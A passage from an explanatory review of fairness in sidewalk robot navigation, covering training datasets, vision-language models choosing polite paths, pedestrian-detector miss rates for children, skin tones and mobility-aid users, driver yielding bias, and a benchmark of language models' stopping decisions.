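What a robot learns from ratings depends on who gives them. If 95 of 100 raters walk briskly and prefer a robot that goes first, and the other five use wheelchairs and prefer one that waits, a single cost function fitted to all the answers will mostly reflect the 95. Onlookers may also judge differently from the person who has to wait, as the imagined pedestrians and passengers did in the golf-cart survey.

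Datasets of human judgements about robots can have few judges. In *SocNav1* (2019), a dataset in which people score pictures of a robot among people, nine people produced the 3,758 labelled scenes in one part. Across the whole dataset, 48% of the scenes have only one label, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed. The scenes are also static, so a robot can learn from them where not to stand, but not how long to wait.

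More recent work trains language models on preferences. In *E-SocialNav*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model on examples and then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more probable and the worse one less so. The trained model matched human annotations more closely than GPT-4o and Claude, which had no special training. It therefore imitates the annotators better, but they may not share the views of the people the robot encounters.

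### Who is in the recordings

Four operators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, recorded SCAND on the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. They steered a four-legged robot and a wheeled one for 8.7 hours, walking about two metres behind. Karnan and colleagues describe the passers-by as mostly students, faculty and others who use the campus. Some recordings come from football game days, which probably drew a wider public. The tags on the recordings cover twelve kinds of situation but don't describe the people, and the researchers do not say whether any wheelchair user, cane user or child appears. They warn that the data may contain regional habits, such as keeping to the right.

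*Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues, 2023) presents MuSoHu, a dataset that records people walking instead of robots. Demonstrators wearing a helmet fitted with sensors collected about 20 hours of data around George Mason University and the Washington area. The researchers report 13 demonstrators in one part of the paper and seven in another, and don't give their ages or say whether any were disabled. One example mentions a family, so the data may well include children, but none of the 17 tags identifies children or disabled people.

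SCAND and MuSoHu contain few examples of yielding that a robot could learn from. SCAND has 15 tags for narrow doorways, but they mark places where the robot had to wait for somebody to open the door. MuSoHu has 45 tags for doorways, 15 for lift rides and five for waiting in line, compared with 210 for walking against oncoming traffic. At many places, its demonstrators repeated the walk in a casual, a neutral and a hurried manner. A robot that copied all three but ignored the labels would sometimes hurry when it had no need to.

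Other collections have different gaps. *Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes* (2022) notes that pedestrian recordings made without a robot may miss how people react to one. THÖR, an hour of recordings from a laboratory room, includes a robot, but according to Karnan and colleagues the robot followed a fixed path and never adjusted to anybody. Software trained on THÖR would therefore have examples of people giving way to a robot, but none of a robot giving way to people. ACME, the collection from Marpally and colleagues, covers more countries but also relies on human operators. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) concludes that real-world datasets still lack scale and diversity of social interactions.

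If a dataset does not label disability, a developer cannot calculate how often the trained robot fails disabled people, even though they may appear in the data. Guessing at disability from old footage would raise the same privacy problem as a robot that recognises mobility aids. It would be better to pay people who use wheelchairs, canes and walking frames to take part in data collection, and to ask them after each encounter whether they were content with who went first.

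### Asking a vision-language model what is polite

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so an engineer can show it the view from the robot's camera and ask what would be polite. It has learned about queues, photographs and ladders from far more material than any robot dataset contains.

*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot whose planner generates three to six collision-free paths and draws them on the camera image. A vision-language model, standing in for "the average human", then picks one. The model learned from 4,851 images from the SCAND recordings. GPT-4o, a larger model, had chosen the best path for each image, so the recordings provided only the scenes, not the examples of polite behaviour.

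The researchers staged four scenes, including a queue at a vending machine, and ran each planner three times in each. Their robot never entered the space between people who were queuing, talking or taking photographs, or the fall zone around a worker on a ladder. In the queue scene, a robot using a planner that tries to predict how groups move spent 20 seconds of its 47-second trip inside the line. The results are encouraging for recognising queues, but three runs with people in assigned positions are weak evidence of how the robot would perform on a busy street. The model also uses only the current image, so it can miss a queue that extends out of view and has no record of how long somebody has already waited.

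The model also does not decide who goes first. It has to choose a path, and waiting for someone to pass is not an option. A separate controller sets the speed using a hand-written rule. The rule normally divides the effort of avoiding a collision equally between robot and person, and gives the robot a larger share when somebody is heading straight for it. An equal split is reasonable between two people on foot, but half is too much to expect of somebody who cannot easily turn.

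Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSON*, come closer to asking what a robot should do. They took 10,110 images from MuSoHu, had an AI model draft an answer for each, and asked nine experts to choose the most socially appropriate action, whatever the demonstrator had done. The experts chose stopping in only 5.5% of images. After training, the best of ten models agreed with the experts 78% of the time overall, but 85% when the answer was to move forward and 62.5% when it was to stop. A model can therefore score well overall and still miss more than a third of the moments when it should stop. Reversing is not one of the six possible actions, so a robot trained on these labels could not learn to back out of the scaffolding.

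Judging politeness also requires reading the scene accurately. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked people and models thousands of questions about 60 SCAND scenes, such as where people were moving and whether they were responding to the robot. The best model's answers matched an individual person's 62% of the time, compared with 60% for another person's answers and 64% for a simple program with hand-written rules. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Even the most popular human answer, which sets the upper limit, matched individual answers only 74% of the time, so a model trained to give that answer will often contradict somebody who watched the same scene.

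The instructions an engineer gives the model are a policy on yielding. *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2026) examines different wordings, including "Perform competitively against humans". This is presumably meant to get a better answer than a person would give, but it is an odd instruction for a robot that should let people go first. A city that wants to know how such a robot sets priorities should ask to see its instructions and ask whether the model's answers change with the apparent age, ethnicity or disability of the people in the picture.

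### Correcting a robot that has learned unfair habits

In 2021, Hurtado and colleagues proposed a framework for dealing with bias that developers discover only after a robot is in use. They argue that a robot that imitates people can learn their discrimination as well as their manners. In one of their examples, a hospital robot learns from past records that women wait longer in emergency rooms, and therefore makes them wait longer for medicine. They also cite an assistive robot whose developers excluded women from its real-world tests.

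Their remedy, which they call relearning, has four steps. The robot keeps a log of its encounters, including distances, speeds, collisions and how confidently it detected each person. Software sorts the log into clusters of similar encounters. It then measures how strongly each cluster is associated with a protected characteristic such as age or disability. If the association D exceeds a threshold u, so that

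D > u

the software raises an alarm or reduces the reward from which the robot learns, and the robot gradually adopts a different behaviour. For example, if encounters in which the robot cuts in turn out to be mostly encounters with wheelchair users, cutting in becomes less rewarding.

The idea is sensible, but it is still an early proposal. Hurtado and colleagues applied the framework to three imagined cases (a cleaning robot and a guide robot in a shopping mall, and a medicine robot in a hospital) but did not test it on a robot or in simulation. They acknowledge that operators rarely know people's demographic details, and suggest that unusual clusters could trigger a review without those details. That would protect privacy better, though someone would still have to find out who was in the cluster. A pattern would also take a long time to emerge if a robot met only two wheelchair users a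 month.

The penalty could also lead a robot to cut in on everybody equally often, since this would break the association, just as strict equality allowed the robot at the scaffolding to yield to nobody. The reward should therefore penalise the harm itself as well as its uneven distribution. People also have to decide which differences in treatment are justified, because slowing down for older people would form a cluster too.

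### Steering learned behaviour with four settings

*SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator adjust learned behaviour without retraining the robot. Four settings, each from −1 to +1, control how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it yields, and how far it respects groups. For every setting except passing side, zero is neutral and higher values make the robot more considerate.

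The planner is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a path emerges. Because different noise leads to different paths, it can propose passing on the left or on the right, where a cloned planner might average the two and drive straight at the person. At each step the software makes one prediction that ignores the settings and one for each setting in use, and combines them:

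adjusted prediction = plain prediction + Σ weight × (prediction with the setting − plain prediction)

A separate program then adjusts the path to fit the robot's physical limits and keep it clear of people and obstacles. If that fails, the robot stops.

The researchers tested the settings in 500 simulated scenes with corridors, crossings, overtaking and groups. The table gives the share of time the robot spent just ahead of a walking person, and the share it spent less than 1.5 seconds from contact with somebody.

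| Setting | In front of a walking person | Less than 1.5 s from contact | Trips that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding −1 | 3.00% | 1.03% | 4% |
| All neutral | 2.31% | 0.38% | 4% |
| Yielding +1 | 0.58% | 0.19% | 3% |
| Distance +1 | 0.00% | 0.02% | 5% |
| All four +1 | 0.18% | 0.06% | 0% |

Raising the yielding setting from −1 to +1 reduced both problems by about four fifths without increasing the number of trips that ran out of time. The distance setting reduced them further. Turning up all the settings worked less well than turning up distance alone, probably because the settings share a fixed total weight. An operator can't assume that a control labelled "yielding" affects yielding the most, and should measure the result.

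Passing side is the most immediately useful setting. Adjusting it shifted the robot's score from −0.71 to +0.76 on a scale from −1 to +1, where each end means always passing on one particular side. A company could use it to adapt one planner to both Singapore and Germany.

We can learn less from the experiments about who goes first. The simulated pedestrians reacted to one another but not to the robot, so the robot could not rely on their help, but they also could not respond if it offered to wait. All the pedestrians were circles half a metre across, narrower than a person in a wheelchair. Each plan covered only 1.6 seconds, but the decision at the scaffolding requires looking at least eight seconds ahead. None of the measures counts the time a person loses, though some simulators can measure this. The review *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) lists one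 for doorway conflicts that records the human's time to goal. Schaible and colleagues also ran their planner on a real wheeled robot and reproduced the different styles, but they report no ratings from the people it met.

The planner learned from demonstrations produced by another program, not by people. That program generated many paths and kept those with the lowest hand-written social cost. This avoids copying the habits of four operators on a campus, but an engineer still decides what counts as considerate.

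### What to fix by rule and what to learn

The sample rule for narrow places and the minimum safety distances should stay fixed, because none of these methods can learn from recordings how a robot should treat people who don't appear in them. Any exception that lets a robot go first should also be written down, because a robot that learned exceptions from past deliveries could learn to treat a late lunch delivery as urgent.

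Learning is better suited to recognising the situation. A robot may learn to tell a queue from a row of obstacles, guess which people belong together, predict where somebody is heading and find a good place to pull over. It may also learn the local passing side and how early to slow down. If it gets one of these wrong, the fixed rule still limits the harm, provided the learned part can only add to the time and room that the rule gives. For example, the robot waits longer if a vision-language model judges that a man leaning on a wall needs more time, but it never waits less than the rule requires, even if the model judges that he won't mind.

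The rule also has to run on the robot itself. Fang and colleagues ran their model on a remote server, but a robot that loses its connection at the entrance to the scaffolding still has to determine whom to let through. In a planner like SoGuDiff, the operator should lock the yielding and distance settings so that nobody can set them below neutral to speed up deliveries.

Operators who record new demonstrations should follow the rule while they steer. Otherwise the robot will learn a habit that conflicts with the rule, and the planner will have to override it at every doorway.

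## Testing whether the robot sees everyone equally well

The fixed rule for narrow places protects only the people a robot detects. If its cameras miss a child at the far end of the scaffolding, the robot treats the passage as free and drives in, however long its waiting times are. Researchers have studied unequal detection mostly in software for cars and much less in robots, so the largest tests below concern car cameras.

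### Miss rates and confidence thresholds

To measure a detector's miss rate, testers need images in which someone has drawn a box around every pedestrian. The detector then draws its own boxes on the same images. By the usual convention, it has found a pedestrian if the overlap between its box and the hand-drawn one is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The miss rate is the fraction of pedestrians it fails to find.

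The detector also gives each box a confidence score from 0 to 1, and engineers set a threshold below which the software ignores the box. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors at four thresholds on 194,909 pedestrians in images taken from cars in 31 European cities. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7% of the pedestrians when every box counted, but 61% when only boxes scoring at least 0.75 counted.

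The threshold can also change the gap between groups. With one general-purpose detector, the miss rate for people whose legs were straight and close together was 4.6 percentage points higher than for other people at a threshold of zero, and 15.7 points higher at 0.75. A lower threshold detects more people but also causes more false alarms, and a robot that stops for shadows and litter bins gets in people's way. Testers should therefore use the same threshold the robot uses in operation.

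### Comparing two groups

Suppose a tester puts a delivery robot in front of 400 adults on foot and 100 wheelchair users (all the counts in this example are invented). It misses 20 of the adults and 12 of the wheelchair users, so the miss rates are 5% and 12%, and the gap is 7 points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

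(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The margin of error here is 6.7 points, so the interval runs from 0.3 to 13.7 points. The robot probably misses wheelchair users more often, but the true gap could be trivial or nearly twice the measured one.

If the tester had found only 50 wheelchair users and the robot had missed six, the miss rates would be unchanged, but the interval for the difference between the groups would run from −2.3 to 16.3 percentage points. The operator could truthfully report "no significant difference", but this would not be evidence that the robot sees both groups equally well. Testing thousands more adults on foot would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

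The test should count each person once. A camera that takes 15 pictures a second produces 450 images of one wheelchair user in half a minute, and counting them as 450 people would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

### Children, and the effect of darkness

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared the results of 33 detection methods on one set of street photographs. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. But only about 41 of the 589 labelled pedestrians (7%) were children. Because every method was tested on the same few children, the 24 results are not independent.

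*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023; presented at the software engineering conference FSE in 2025) confirmed the pattern in a much larger test, running eight detectors on 8,311 images taken from cars in Europe and the United States. Two people labelled the age group and gender of each pedestrian who was at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible. All eight detectors did significantly worse on children, missing 43.9% of the 591 children on average, compared with 23.8% of the 19,524 adults.

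CSP had the smallest gap, 12.7 points, but it missed half of the children and 38% of the adults. Faster R-CNN missed fewer of both, 26% of the children and 5% of the adults, although its gap was 20.8 points (17.3 to 24.4 by the formula above). A buyer should therefore look first at a detector's miss rate for the group it misses most often, and then at the gap.

Darkness made detection worse for every group, as the averages for the eight detectors show.

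| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male pedestrians | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female pedestrians | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The gap in miss rates between children and adults was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night, but only 20.1 for all the images together. The combined gap is smaller because about a quarter of the adults, but only 12% of the children, appeared in night images, which raised the adults' overall miss rate more. Pooling day and night images can therefore understate a gap, so testers should compare groups under the same lighting.

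There was no gender gap to speak of by day, but at night six of the eight detectors missed female pedestrians significantly more often.

An age gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In rainy images, three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians no longer had a significant age gap, but the average gap across all eight detectors was almost the same as in dry weather (21.6 points against 21.3). Judging from the percentages, the rainy images contained only 20 children, too few for any but a very large gap to be statistically significant.

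### Skin tone

The best-known figure on skin tone is out of date. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, a press release about the same research, reported that detection accuracy was just over 7.5% higher for light-skinned pedestrians. In the final version of the research, the detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% of dark-skinned ones. Three of the eight detectors had a significant gap, and all three missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

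*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), however, cites earlier research in which detectors recognised light-skinned people more reliably. Only one of Li and colleagues' four image collections had skin tone labels, and their percentages imply that it showed 119 dark-skinned pedestrians at night, so a gap of several percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. An operator therefore can't rely on either result and has to test the robot's own detector, including after dark.

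### Why detectors miss some people more

Size is the most obvious reason for missing children. A person's height in an image is roughly

height in pixels = f × real height / distance

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 600 and the robot is waiting two metres short of the scaffolding, 14 metres from the far end. An adult 1.7 metres tall standing there is 73 pixels high, and a child one metre tall is 43. The child would have been too small for Li and colleagues to include, so their results say nothing about detection at that distance with such a camera.

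A second reason is that detectors have fewer examples of children to learn from. Brandão notes that children are often in school when people take street photographs, and that they run, play and bend down more than adults do. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes. They did not compare children with adults who appeared the same size in the image, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to size.

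Posture also affects the miss rate. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that it averaged 6.8 points higher for people with straight legs close together, which usually means they are standing still. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than from behind. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised it by 21 points, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. These gaps hardly changed when the researchers left out everyone shorter than 110 pixels, so size doesn't explain them.

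Missing these people is a problem for a robot that has to yield. Someone who has stopped to let it pass is standing still, someone crossing its path appears side-on, and a low wall or parked car can easily hide a person's legs.

### Wheelchairs, canes and people on the ground

Li and colleagues did not label disability because they thought it too hard to identify consistently in images from cars. Moura (2022), a disability-rights brief on self-driving vehicles, calls the evidence on disabled pedestrians anecdotal. It describes a researcher who showed a model images of her friend, who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet. The model didn't recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the car should drive on and hit her, according to the passage quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly. One case doesn't give a miss rate, but it is a good reason to include people who move in unusual ways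 in a test.

In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven detectors on video of people with mobility aids in a Montreal car park. They scored them by average precision, which measures how well a detector finds people and puts them in the right category without false alarms. YOLOX, the best detector overall, scored 89% for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 66% for pedestrians without aids, 47% for people walking with a walker and 16% for cane users.

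The detectors often labelled cane users as ordinary pedestrians, so the 16% doesn't mean that YOLOX missed 84% of them. A robot would still have detected a person but could not have identified them as needing extra time, which is one more reason to make the uniform rule generous. The results are also weak evidence of how well a sidewalk robot would recognise real users, because the people in the video were graduate students playing the part and the camera stood on a four-metre pole.

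There has been some research on detecting people who are lying on the ground, mostly indoors. *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* (2017) describes a robot that patrolled two laboratory rooms with a depth camera and combined its detections from several viewpoints. It had found everyone on the floor after four patrols of each room, but a delivery robot has to detect a person on a single approach. None of these studies gives a separate miss rate for people who are crouching.

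### From a car's camera to a robot's

Camera height can make a large difference. *Omobot* (Ahamad, Ataei and colleagues, 2024) describes a home robot that looks for people who have fallen, using a camera 15 centimetres above the floor. When the researchers altered its images to look as if they came from a height of 1.5 metres, the accuracy of fall detection rose by 6% with a small detector and 12% with a large one. They attribute this to the training images, which were taken from human height.

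Detectors also miss many pedestrians when the camera looks down from above. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a common detector found only 43% of pedestrians in one elevated-camera scene and 26% in another. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) argues that the camera height, motion and object categories of vehicle datasets don't transfer to the sidewalk at all. That claim is too strong for detecting people, since children are small and under-represented at any camera height, but the exact percentages may not transfer.

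Distance could raise or lower a robot's miss rates. People on a sidewalk are often closer than people in front of a car, so they look larger and may be easier to detect. But in *JRDB* (2019), a collection of recordings from a mobile robot, one detector was much worse at placing its boxes around people who were very close. All three detectors in that test did worse outdoors and when people were partly hidden.

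A slow robot also gets many chances to detect the same person, as Brandão pointed out for cars. If a detector misses a child in 26% of images, and the misses are independent, it will miss the child five times in a row only about once in 840 attempts. In practice the misses are not independent, because a child behind a bin in one image is probably still behind it in the next. For yielding, the tester should record how far away each person was when the robot first detected them reliably. Detecting the child at three metres may be early enough to prevent a collision but too late to yield, because the robot is already in the passage.

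The age gap probably runs in the same direction for sidewalk robots, but its size can't be inferred from these studies, because none of them measured miss rates by age, skin tone or disability from a sidewalk robot's camera. The results also don't carry over to vision-language models, which were trained on different data. Researchers have begun testing such models by age and gender on images taken from cars, but a robot that relies on such a model needs its own test.

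### What laser and depth sensors change

A laser scanner measures the distance to surfaces using its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera. It can detect a wheelchair user as an obstacle even if the software doesn't recognise them as a person. This helps more with avoiding collisions than with yielding, because a planner that receives only an obstacle's position may steer the robot round the person as it would round a bin.

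Some systems first detect people in colour images and then use depth to work out where those people are. The robotic wheelchair in *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) works this way. Its position estimates were usually accurate to within 10 centimetres, but this method gives no position for anyone the colour detector misses. A buyer should ask whether the depth sensor can stop the robot by itself.

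Software can also learn to recognise people from laser data, but examples are again scarce. *DROW* (2016) presents a laser detector that worked well for wheelchairs but less well for walkers, which it often confused with wheelchairs. The training data contained far more wheelchairs than walkers. A scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane may also miss someone lying on the ground, because the beam can pass over them.

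A robot may treat some people worse even after all its sensors have detected them. For example, RSEAT (2025), a transport research project, found that two path-prediction models were less accurate for children and older adults.

### Narrowing the gaps

Further training on pedestrian images can narrow some detection gaps but widen others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared a general-purpose detector with a version trained further on pedestrian images taken from cars. At a threshold of 0.25, the extra training reduced the effect of a hidden left ankle from 32.7 points to 20.9. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 3.7 points to 7.9, and the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. A developer who adds images of children or wheelchair users should therefore repeat the test for every group.

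Li and colleagues suggest brightening images and raising their contrast, because the age gap was smallest in the images with the most contrast. They did not test this, and those images may have differed in other ways. Changing the viewpoint, as Ahamad and colleagues did, has a measured benefit, but only for detecting falls. Thermal cameras work without light. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) proposes them for traffic lights that give people with restricted mobility longer to cross.

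An operator can also make the yielding rule depend less on recognition. Before the robot enters the scaffolding, its laser or depth sensor could check that the whole passage is empty, and the robot would stay out if the passage contained any unidentified object. The robot would therefore wait for a child whom the detector had missed, although an abandoned box would also hold up deliveries until a remote operator looked at the camera image.

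## Testing whether the robot yields equally to everyone

A robot can detect two people equally well and still give way to one of them more often. Testers measure this with the yield rate, the share of comparable encounters in which the robot gives way. Comparable encounters are hard to find because people meet a robot in different places, at different speeds and in different light. Most of the evidence is about cars. It came first from human drivers and more recently from AI models that might one day drive. The evidence on human drivers is relevant because a model may learn their habits from recordings or text.

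### How drivers treat different pedestrians

In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) describe an experiment in Portland, Oregon, in which three Black men and three White men took turns waiting at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights. All six were in their twenties, had a similar height and build, and wore the same grey shirt and khaki trousers. Over 88 crossings, the Black men waited 32% longer than the White men.

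According to Goddard, Kahn and Adkins's fuller report (2014), the Black men waited 9.8 seconds on average and the White men 7.4. The first car stopped for the Black men in 49% of crossings and for the White men in 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap widened after the first car, perhaps because drivers copied the car in front. Two or more cars drove past the Black men in 45% of crossings and past the White men in 22%. Oregon law didn't require drivers to stop, because the men stayed on the kerb. The experiment therefore measured courtesy, which people meeting a robot in a corridor also depend on.

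The experiment's main weakness is that it had only six pedestrians. Each crossed about 15 times, and the analysis treated every crossing as independent. If one of the Black men happened to look less ready to step out, the analysis would count that as an effect of race.

Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested drivers again with men and women at another Portland crossing, before and after the city marked it. Before the change, a driver stopped in 19% of 319 crossings, with no clear difference between groups. Afterwards, a driver stopped in 97% of 409 crossings, but the first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black ones. Waiting times did not differ significantly this time, but drivers stopped past the stop line in 71% of crossings by Black men and 48% of those by White men.

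A robot's yield rates can be equal because it yields to almost nobody, and a robot that stops for everyone can still stop closer to some people than to others. A tester should therefore record the stopping distance as well as whether the robot stopped.

In *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues analysed 2,767 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle, filmed at two intersections in Austin, Texas, in spring 2024. They judged the pedestrians' characteristics from the video.

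| Pedestrian | Drivers who failed to yield |
|---|---|
| Light skin | 12.5% |
| Medium skin | 16.2% |
| Dark skin | 16.9% |
| Young adult | 11.5% |
| Over 40 | 23.2% |
| No visible signs of housing insecurity | 12.7% |
| Visible signs of housing insecurity | 39.7% |

The researchers then adjusted for other differences, including whether the pedestrian was crossing legally. Drivers were still 22% more likely to fail to yield to people with medium or dark skin, 85% more likely for people over 40, and 113% more likely for people who looked homeless. The last figure comes from only about 58 encounters. The observers didn't record walking speed, so the adjustment leaves it out. Haddad and colleagues suggest that drivers lose patience with older people who cross slowly. A robot could also fail to yield to slow walkers if its planner penalizes time spent waiting.

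Drivers do not yield less to every group that might expect it. Haddad and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that drivers usually yield more to women. They also cite an English study that found no significant difference for people using a wheelchair or walking stick. Goddard and colleagues cite an older experiment in which drivers yielded more often to people carrying a cane.

### A test that changes only the description

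In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI models also treat pedestrians unequally. Their benchmark, FairYield, has one test for language models, which take text and answer in text, and another for vision-language models.

The researchers started with 23,812 images taken from cars, each with one labelled pedestrian. For the text test, they picked 3,346 in which the pedestrian was close to the car and about to cross. A vision-language model described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers deleted any mention of the pedestrian's gender and discarded scenes whose descriptions implied that the driver had to stop, leaving 3,157 scenes.

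The researchers then copied every scene many times and added a different description of the pedestrian to each copy, such as a woman, a blind person or a Muslim. The descriptions covered gender, ethnicity, skin tone, religion, disability, age and wealth, and some combined gender with another characteristic. Four language models decided whether the car should stop. For each copy, the researchers took whichever answer the model rated as more probable, so rerunning the test would give the same result. Because the copies of a scene are otherwise identical, any difference in a model's answers must come from the added words.

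| Model | Median stop rate | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 10% for "paralysed"; 61% for "female"; 92% with no gender given |
| Llama-3.1 | Nearly 100% | 95% for "paralysed"; at least 99.6% for every other disability description |
| Mistral | Nearly 100% | 98% for "female" and 97% for "male"; lower for several disability and age groups |
| GPT-4o | Nearly 100% | Half a point lower for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones |

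The differences in how often Qwen-3 stopped for different people are too large to dismiss. It also stopped less often for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD, and considerably less often for some combinations of gender with age, ethnicity or disability. Qwen-3 stopped most often when the extra sentence gave the person's disability status as unclear or described them as nondisabled, so the presence of that sentence alone doesn't explain the differences.

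All four models stopped less often for pedestrians described as paralysed. This may be because "paralysed" seems to contradict the scene, in which somebody steps into the road, so the model predicts that the person won't cross. Yoldas and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Even if it is right, the error is dangerous, because someone with paralysed legs may well be crossing in a wheelchair.

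Differences between stopping rates near 100% are easy to misjudge. Llama-3.1's 95% means that it failed to stop in 5% of scenes with a paralysed pedestrian, at least 12 times its failure rate for any other disability (at most 0.4%). GPT-4o's half-point difference amounts to about 16 scenes out of 3,157. In a test this large, such a difference can be statistically significant, but that doesn't show that it matters in practice.

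High stop rates can also hide differences, because the test counts only answers that change. If a description lowers the probability of "stop" from 99% to 60%, the model still stops, so the yield rate stays the same. In a slightly harder scene, the same description might change the answer, so testers should compare the probabilities too.

The text results poorly fit the explanation the paper's title suggests, that models inherit their biases from drivers. Qwen-3 stopped less for women than for men and less for most disabled people than for nondisabled people, whereas human drivers tend to favour women and, in the studies above, did not disfavour people with canes or wheelchairs. Testing only for known human biases would have missed Qwen-3's worst failure.

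### A weaker test with images

Two photographs of the same street that differ only in the pedestrian's ethnicity are harder to find. For vision-language models, Yoldas and colleagues therefore relied on the models' own judgements of all 23,812 images. They first asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether a stop was necessary and enough for them to cross safely. When the model answered yes, they asked separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics probably were. They then compared stop rates between the guessed groups. They left out GPT-4o because it refused to guess these characteristics.

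| Model | Median stop rate | Stop rates by guessed group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | Female 35%, male 28% |
| SPHINX | 15% | Black and Southeast Asian 20%; White, Hispanic and East Asian 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | Fair skin 7%, dark skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | Indian 50%, most other ethnicities below 4% |

The low medians are more alarming than the gaps between groups. The model had already indicated that the car needed to stop in these images, yet even the best model's answer to a direct question was usually that the car should drive on. None of the four would be safe to use on its own for deciding when to yield, even if it treated everyone equally.

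The models differ in which groups they stop for more often. Qwen-2.5-VL's pattern resembles the racial bias found in Portland, but SPHINX stopped twice as often for people it classed as Black as for those it classed as White. LLaVA-NeXT's 50% rate is so far from its other rates that a buyer should ask how many images it is based on.

It is also unclear whether the person or the scene caused these differences. As an invented example, suppose a model stops in 10% of daytime images and 2% of night-time ones, whatever the person looks like. It applies the label "dark skin" mostly at night, so night-time images make up 80% of that group but only 20% of the "fair skin" group. The model would then stop in 3.6% of the "dark skin" images and 8.4% of the "fair skin" images, although skin tone had no effect on any decision. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may influence the image test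 and consider it less robust than the text test.

Comparing images taken in similar light, at similar distances and on similar streets would reduce the problem. It would be better to edit each image so that only the person's skin tone or apparent age changes. Editing can leave traces that affect the model, so testers should compare edited versions with each other instead of with the original.

### From cars to robots

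FairYield shows that a model can change its decision because of a word that should make no difference, but the models received only single road scenes and a question about stopping a car, so the result may not carry over to a delivery robot. A robot can watch someone for several seconds, and it can wait, back up or move aside. If the robot follows a fixed rule in narrow places, the model might not affect who goes first.

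Another limit is that none of the models is among the leading ones of late 2026, and newer models may behave better or have different biases. Apart from GPT-4o, the models are also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Their size is less of a drawback for robots, because large models are hard to run on board. Yoldas and colleagues chose small models partly for this reason when studying vehicles, and a delivery robot has even less room for a computer. An operator therefore can't assume that good results from a large model apply to the smaller one on the robot.

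### Removing descriptions of people

On average, the models in FairYield stopped more often when they had no information about the pedestrian's group. Yoldas and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out such information before the model decides, although they haven't tested how well this works. Filtering could help in systems where one model describes the scene in words and another chooses the action. The model that wrote FairYield's scenes mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked.

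Filtering would not help every model, since Mistral stopped slightly less often when the text gave no gender. A filter that removes only obvious words also leaves clues. Observers in Haddad and colleagues' study identified people as possibly homeless from layered clothing, bags and shopping carts, and a language model could draw the same conclusion from "a man pushing a cart full of bags". A vision-language model that goes straight from the image to an action has no text to filter.

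The bigger problem is that a filter can remove details the robot needs. If it changes "a wheelchair user is approaching" to "a person is approaching", the description no longer shows why the robot should allow 12 seconds at the scaffolding instead of 8.6. A better filter would replace the group with the person's speed and the width they need, both of which the robot can measure, as in "a person is approaching at 1.0 metre per second and needs 91 centimetres of clear width".

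A filter also leaves group labels out of the robot's records, which makes unequal treatment harder to find afterwards. Similarly, GPT-4o could not be included in the image test because it refused to guess. The operator can check the filter itself by running copies of a scene description through it that differ only in ethnicity. If the filter works, its outputs will be identical.

### Language models that control robots

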